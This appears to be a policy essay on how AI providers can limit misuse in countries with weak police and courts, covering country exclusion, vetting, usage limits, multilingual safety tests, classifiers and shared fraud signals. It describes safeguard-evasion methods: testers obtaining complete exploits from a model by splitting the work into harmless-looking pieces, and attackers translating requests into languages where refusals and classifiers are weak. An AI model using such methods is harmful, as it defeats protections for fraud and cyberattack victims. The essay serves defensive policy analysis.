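Excluding a country removes honest people more reliably than abusers. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 100 abusers in a country use a service before the provider excludes it. If 95% of the honest people leave but only 40% of the abusers do, 5,000 honest people and 60 abusers keep using the service through VPNs. The share of users who are abusers rises from about one in 1,000 to one in 84. VPN use from that country is now a better warning sign, but a provider that bans everyone who evades the restriction still closes about 83 honest accounts for each abusive one.

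A provider that blocks a country's access to cyber capabilities must also count the defenders it turns away, since attackers elsewhere can still target their systems. In a hypothetical country, 50 attackers would each use a new capability to do $200,000 of damage a year, and 300 organisations would each use it to prevent $20,000 of damage a year.

| Policy | Damage by attackers | Damage prevented by defenders | Net result |
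| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open to everyone | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million lost |
| Country excluded, 20% of attackers stopped | $8 million | $0 | $8 million lost |
| Country excluded, 80% of attackers stopped | $2 million | $0 | $2 million lost |
| Vetting stops 80% of attackers and admits 200 organisations | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million gained |

Exclusion beats open access here only if it stops more than 60% of the attackers. Vetting that admits 200 of the organisations needs to stop only 40% of the attackers to do as well as the better of the two exclusions. A provider could therefore accept fairly poor vetting in a country with weak records and still do less harm than it would by shutting the country out.

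When a capability could help kill thousands of people, stopping attackers matters more than preserving access for local defenders. But a provider should not rely on a country list that attackers can bypass with a VPN.

Before excluding a country, a provider should be able to answer yes to four questions:

1. Does the danger come from something particular to the country, such as a government that can force companies to hand over what they learn? Weak police and poor identity records are not enough, because they make users harder to check without making them more dangerous.
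2. Does exclusion stop a large share of the people it is meant to stop? The provider can estimate this from the accounts it later traces to the country.
3. Would refusals, vetting or a limit on one capability fail to do the same job?
4. Is the harm prevented greater than the loss to honest users and defenders, including those in the excluded country?

Anthropic's ownership rule passes the first question. The Alibaba case counts against it on the second, though the rule may still keep out subsidiaries that sign contracts in their own names. It does relatively little harm on the fourth, because it does not restrict ordinary Chinese citizens in supported countries.

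OpenAI's exclusion of Russia is harder to defend as a safeguard against influence operations, because the operators who matter most seem to get access anyway, while ordinary Russians lose a useful service. If sanctions or other laws require a provider to exclude a country, its safeguard plan should list the exclusion as a legal duty and give it little credit for reducing misuse. The nationality order fails the third question because a classifier dealt with the reported technique.

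If a country's only problem is unreliable documents, the case for excluding it fails at the first question. The provider should instead restrict only the capabilities that need vetting, and publish a way for local defenders to apply for them. Any exclusion that passes should cover only the capabilities that create the danger. The provider should also set a review date for when it expects open-weight models to offer the same capabilities, because after that the exclusion mostly keeps out people who follow rules.

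## Safeguards that work without police or courts

A provider that keeps its service open where enforcement is weak needs ways to stop misuse that don't depend on police or courts. It has the most control over its own model and accounts, so a reviewer should start there. Messaging companies, advertising platforms and banks can stop some of the misuse the provider misses, and people likely to be targeted can protect themselves from some of the rest.

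### Withholding a task from every ordinary account

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to their *System Card* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has classifiers that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Fable will look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This limit depends only on the task, so it works equally well when a user has a false passport.

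Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to build attacks on known vulnerabilities. Fable alone never produced a complete working attack, but in four sessions the testers got one by giving Fable harmless-looking pieces of the job and using a weaker model for the rest. A classifier that checks each request separately can miss an attack split up this way, so a provider should also review each account's requests over several days.

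How people access a model also affects how safely it responds. With its production classifiers switched off, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests on Anthropic's website, where standing instructions guide it, and to 94.67% through the API without such instructions. A harmful response was therefore about 11 times as likely through the API. A safeguard plan should use the API figure for API customers.

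### Usage limits that grow slowly

A low usage limit on new accounts makes each fake account less useful. Suppose a fake account costs 10 cents and lasts three days before it is banned. If new accounts can send 1,000 messages a day, a spammer needs 34 accounts, at a total cost of $3.40, to send 100,000 messages. If the limit is 50 a day for the first two weeks, the spammer needs 667 accounts, at a total cost of $66.70.

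The limit raises the cost of his accounts from $3.40 to $66.70, which alone may not stop him. But he also has to open and run 667 accounts, which gives the provider many more chances to link them. Most new users would never notice the limit, and neither would the man in Phnom Penh. A business that needs more could ask the provider's staff to raise it.

### Refusals in Igbo, Somali and Bengali

A model can refuse a harmful request without a court's help, but only if it recognises the request as harmful in the user's language. Anthropic measured the rates above in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. They are weak evidence of how models behave in Khmer or Igbo, which have much less training data.

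In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models in seven languages. They gave each model 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help, and recorded whether the model fetched the page. On average, the models fetched it for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages.

Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of the English requests and 77% of the Igbo ones. Once it had the page, 44% of its English answers and 80% of its Igbo answers were harmful. Together, these rates mean that roughly 9% of English requests and 62% of Igbo requests led to harmful help. Newer models may do better, but a provider would have to test them to know.

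Small models can look safer in some languages than they are. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in Somali.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Helped, Somali | Unclear answer, Somali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
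| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 |

Most of the answers given in place of refusals were in the wrong language, off topic or incoherent. Nine of the 30 harmful answers in Somali were coherent, and all nine came from Gemma, the model with the best Somali. Some of the apparent safety therefore comes from a poor command of the language, and it could disappear when a better model replaces the old one. Testers should count refusals and failed answers separately.

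Some models are less safe in English than in languages with less data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages and found rates of unsafe answers from 2.3% to 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the configurations did worst in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and failure to understand the requests explained very little of the difference. A provider therefore can't assume the same drop in safety for every model in languages with little data, and has to test each model in each language.

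People who speak the language should check the test results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. An AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15.0% of answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The judge erred most often when a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway.

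### Classifiers in African and Asian languages

Separate classifiers can catch what the model fails to refuse, but many have the same weakness. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 models could judge whether an AI assistant had broken a set of rules in its conversations with a user. The table shows some of their F1 scores, out of 100, which combine the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

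| Classifier | All in English | Conversation in an African language, rules in English | Both in an African language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| NeMoGuard | 37 | 2 | 1 |

The 120B classifier did much better when the rules stayed in English, so a provider can sometimes improve a classifier by keeping its instructions in English. Translating the conversation into English might also help, but only if the translation is good. Abdullahi and colleagues had to drop Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, because its machine-translated conversations scored 0.38 out of 100 for quality.

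*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could make a simpler judgement, whether a request in one of ten African languages was safe. Nearly half of the dedicated safety classifiers scored 53.1 or less, which is close to guessing because about half the requests were safe. Ordinary language models did better. Small classifiers trained on the team's own data were competitive with models up to 30 times their size, so a provider can fix much of this problem by paying for local data.

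Making a weak classifier stricter is a poor substitute for police and courts. The larger model in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed 12.0% of harmful requests in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 1.3% in a group of European and Semitic languages. It also wrongly blocked more harmless requests in the Southeast Asian languages. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch more harmful requests in those languages, but it would also block honest users even more often.

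*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activity can still separate harmful from harmless requests in languages where the models often fail to refuse. A classifier that uses this activity may therefore be a better fix, since it might need less local training data than one that uses the text.

For fraud across borders, a provider should check the model's output as well as the request. A scammer in Phnom Penh may write his instructions in Khmer, but his investment pitch to a widow in Auckland will be in English, the language in which classifiers usually work best. If the scammer were in Auckland and the widow in Phnom Penh, the pitch would be in Khmer, and she would have less protection.

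An attacker can also use a free translator to make a request in the language where the model's safeguards are weakest, provided the model still gives useful answers in it. Weak safeguards in one such language therefore limit protection everywhere, including in countries with good police.

### Sharing signals with messaging companies and banks

Each company sees only part of a scam. In an example from PPC Land, a bank gets customer reports of fake transfer requests, a phone company sees unusual text messages and an advertising platform sees a suspicious campaign. An AI provider may see the script, the address of the fake investment site and the bank account meant to receive the victim's money. Signals from other companies can also help an AI provider, as WhatsApp's tip about Poipet showed.

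The Global Signal Exchange is a shared database of threat signals. It opened in January 2025 with 40 million web addresses and has grown to more than a billion signals, according to the Google Cloud Community. OpenAI has joined Meta, Microsoft, the dating company Match Group and others in an accord to share threat intelligence, according to Google.

The exchange has some measured results. From October 2025 to February 2026, Meta took down over 30,000 fraudulent entities on its platforms using only signals from GovTech Singapore, a government agency, SecurityBrief UK reports. In another case, Britain's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google used to find a cluster of related accounts. The tip helped disrupt almost 50,000 accounts used for fraud and over 5,000 fake websites, according to *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool* (Lagonsin,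 2026).

That is more than 500 accounts for every address shared, and nobody had to arrest the owners. But the owners may have opened new accounts, so these counts don't show how many scammers were stopped. Both sets of signals came from public bodies in countries where victims have somewhere to report a scam. Removing an account protects people in Cambodia too, but a scam that targets only Cambodians may never enter the database.

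Stopping the transfer would protect the widow more directly. Suppose she sends her $40,000 in four equal payments, a week apart. If the AI provider recognises the receiving account after the first payment and her bank holds the second, she loses $10,000. The bank could delay the transfer for a day and telephone her without having to judge who the man is. But major banks and payment companies were still discussing whether to join the exchange when Mobile Europe reported on it.

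### When one company's mistake closes every account

Shared signals also spread errors. The Google Cloud Community describes a system in which a flag at one institution "becomes an alert for the entire network". Suppose 1,000 honest people use the same five services, and each service wrongly flags one user in 1,000. If the services act separately, about five people each lose one account, but if every service automatically acts on the others' flags, those five people lose all their accounts, perhaps including their bank account.

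Anthropic overturned 42,000 of its bans in half a year. If it had passed on each of those bans as a finding of fraud, some of the people banned might have lost access to other services without ever learning why.

Companies should share evidence, such as the address of a fake site, instead of a verdict on a person. The company that receives it should look for its own evidence before closing an account, though it can hold a payment or hide an advertisement in the meantime. Shared evidence should expire, and a company that withdraws it should tell everyone who received it. These rules slow the system down, but a company can lift a one-day hold far more easily than it can reopen a closed bank account.

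### Helping likely victims

ChatGPT users send more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The widow in Auckland could paste one of the man's letters into a chatbot and get a sensible warning.

A victim who speaks Somali may get less help. Dahir also gave the four small models 50 harmless requests in Somali, and the best model gave helpful answers to only 32% of them. Where a model is this weak, a provider would do better to pay a local consumer group to write short warnings about current scams and have messaging companies display them.

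People whose intimate images are circulating need those images taken down, whether or not the police investigate. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, turns a picture into a hash (a digital fingerprint) on the victim's device, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms look for matches, review them and can then remove the picture and block further sharing. SWGfL says Meta plans to add hashes of images it has already removed.

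In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) acted on 221 reports made through Report Remove, a British service for people under 18. These reports involved suspected fake images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The analysts acted on 268 such reports in the first half of 2026 alone, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The IWF works to get such images taken down and can try to block them before anyone shares them, according to its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

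These services help individual victims, but they can't keep up with a model that makes such images freely. Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualised images within days, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026). Each new picture also has a new hash, so the victim may have to start again. The review therefore puts limits on the model before help for victims.

To guard against cyberattacks, a provider can give defenders a new capability before everyone else gets it. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) named 17 companies, mostly large banks and technology firms, that had signed up to support its trusted access scheme. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also got a model to evaluate. The announcement named no national computer emergency team, although that may be the only team a hospital in a poor country can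 call.

OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals and water companies through security firms and American government programmes, and to extend access abroad to "trusted democratic allies and partners". Under that wording, a Cambodian emergency team might wait a long time for access. If a provider doesn't trust a government with the model, it could have an approved security firm use the model to scan the country's hospital systems and give each hospital a list of repairs. This would give the hospitals much of the benefit without giving the government a new means of attack.

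### A release procedure

A provider can turn all this into a decision about whether to release a capability:

1. Set the highest acceptable residual risk for each type of harm before seeing any test results. Apply it to every country, not only to the worldwide average.
2. Calculate the risk with self-contained safeguards alone, using results from the weakest language and the weakest route to the model. Give bans, identity checks, referrals and deterrence no credit.
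3. If the result is within the limit, release the capability. If not, improve those safeguards or withhold the capability from ordinary accounts.
4. Give credit for enforcement only where a recent trial supports it, and use the low end of the range. For harms that could kill thousands of people, give none.
5. Before release, write down what result would make the provider tighten access, who decides and how quickly they must act.

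Suppose the limit is that 10% of misuse attempts may succeed, and refusals and classifiers together stop 85% of attempts in the language where these safeguards are weakest. The other 15% get through, which is over the limit. The provider then tests its bans in two of three countries, with testers who have already got past the model's safeguards.

| Country of the account | Share that bans stop, low estimate | Residual risk |
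| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 6% |
| B | 35% | 9.75% |
| C | No trial, so 0% | 15% |

The provider can release the capability to accounts in A and B but not yet in C. The trials have to include testers who pretend to be in A or B, because attackers in C will try this. The provider could also improve its classifiers until they stop 90% of attempts, and then serve all three countries without relying on bans.

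The provider can use the same numbers to decide when to tighten access. In country B, the risk reaches 10% if bans stop only a third of attempts, so the provider should tighten access there as soon as a new trial finds that bans stop less than that. A new jailbreak that works regardless of language is a reason to recalculate the risk in every country.

OpenAI lists ways to tighten access after release, including stricter blocking, lower quotas, repeated authentication and lower access tiers. Where identity checks are weak, stricter blocking and lower quotas should come first, because someone who bought an account may be able to authenticate again.

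### What to publish for each country

Outsiders can't judge these decisions from a worldwide count of bans. Four figures for each country would tell them much more.

| Figure | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat offending | Share of banned people whom the provider catches on a new account within 90 days | A provider that misses returns will report a low figure |
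| Time to return | Median number of days before a banned person is active again, with results from paid testers shown separately | The people it recognises may be the careless ones |
| Referral outcomes | Number of referrals sent, acknowledged, investigated and acted on | Police may act without telling the provider |
| Wrongful bans | Share of a random sample of bans that a second reviewer would overturn | The reviewer may not know the language |

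Reviewing a random sample of bans can reveal mistakes that nobody appeals. Suppose a provider bans 40,000 accounts in one country and overturns 100 bans on appeal. If a review of 1,000 randomly chosen bans finds that 50 were wrong, the provider has probably made about 2,000 wrongful bans. Appeals could miss even more mistakes where the appeal form isn't in a language that users read.

Fraudsters will read these tables too, and a short time to return in one country may attract them there. The provider can publish the tables a few months late, give ranges and combine figures for small countries, but it should still give the exact figures to an independent auditor.

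### Objections to private safeguards

Stricter defaults burden honest users everywhere because of offenders in a few places. The burden seems small on average. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that, in Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 never triggered a switch to a weaker model. But the switches mainly affect people who work in biology and security, and some of them will encounter one every day.

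For dangerous capabilities, refusing some legitimate requests is justified if the provider keeps the blocked tasks narrow, as Anthropic did when it allowed searches of source code. Refusals are much harder to justify for ordinary fraud. A model that refused to write love letters would annoy millions of people and barely slow a fraudster, who can find another model. Signals and payment holds are better suited to fraud because they act closer to the theft.

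Private enforcement also lacks due process. A company can cut someone off without a hearing, and the person may not learn what the evidence was. The problem is worst where courts are weak, because users there can't realistically sue. An appeal to a human reviewer who can correct every shared signal would help, but the company would still be judging its own decision. The less certain the evidence, the more a company should prefer reversible measures.

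Critics could also argue that the money would do more good if it were spent on building public institutions. Only a state can arrest the manager of a scam compound, and better police would also protect people from crimes that have nothing to do with AI. But reform takes years, while an open-weight model may match a new capability within months. Extra money also won't help much if the fraud ring pays the police commander.

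The Global Signal Exchange's best results began with good information that public agencies had collected. A provider with money to spend abroad could help fund a national fraud-reporting line or a computer emergency response team. Neither needs arrest powers, and a reporting line in Phnom Penh could supply the signals about Cambodian victims that companies now lack.
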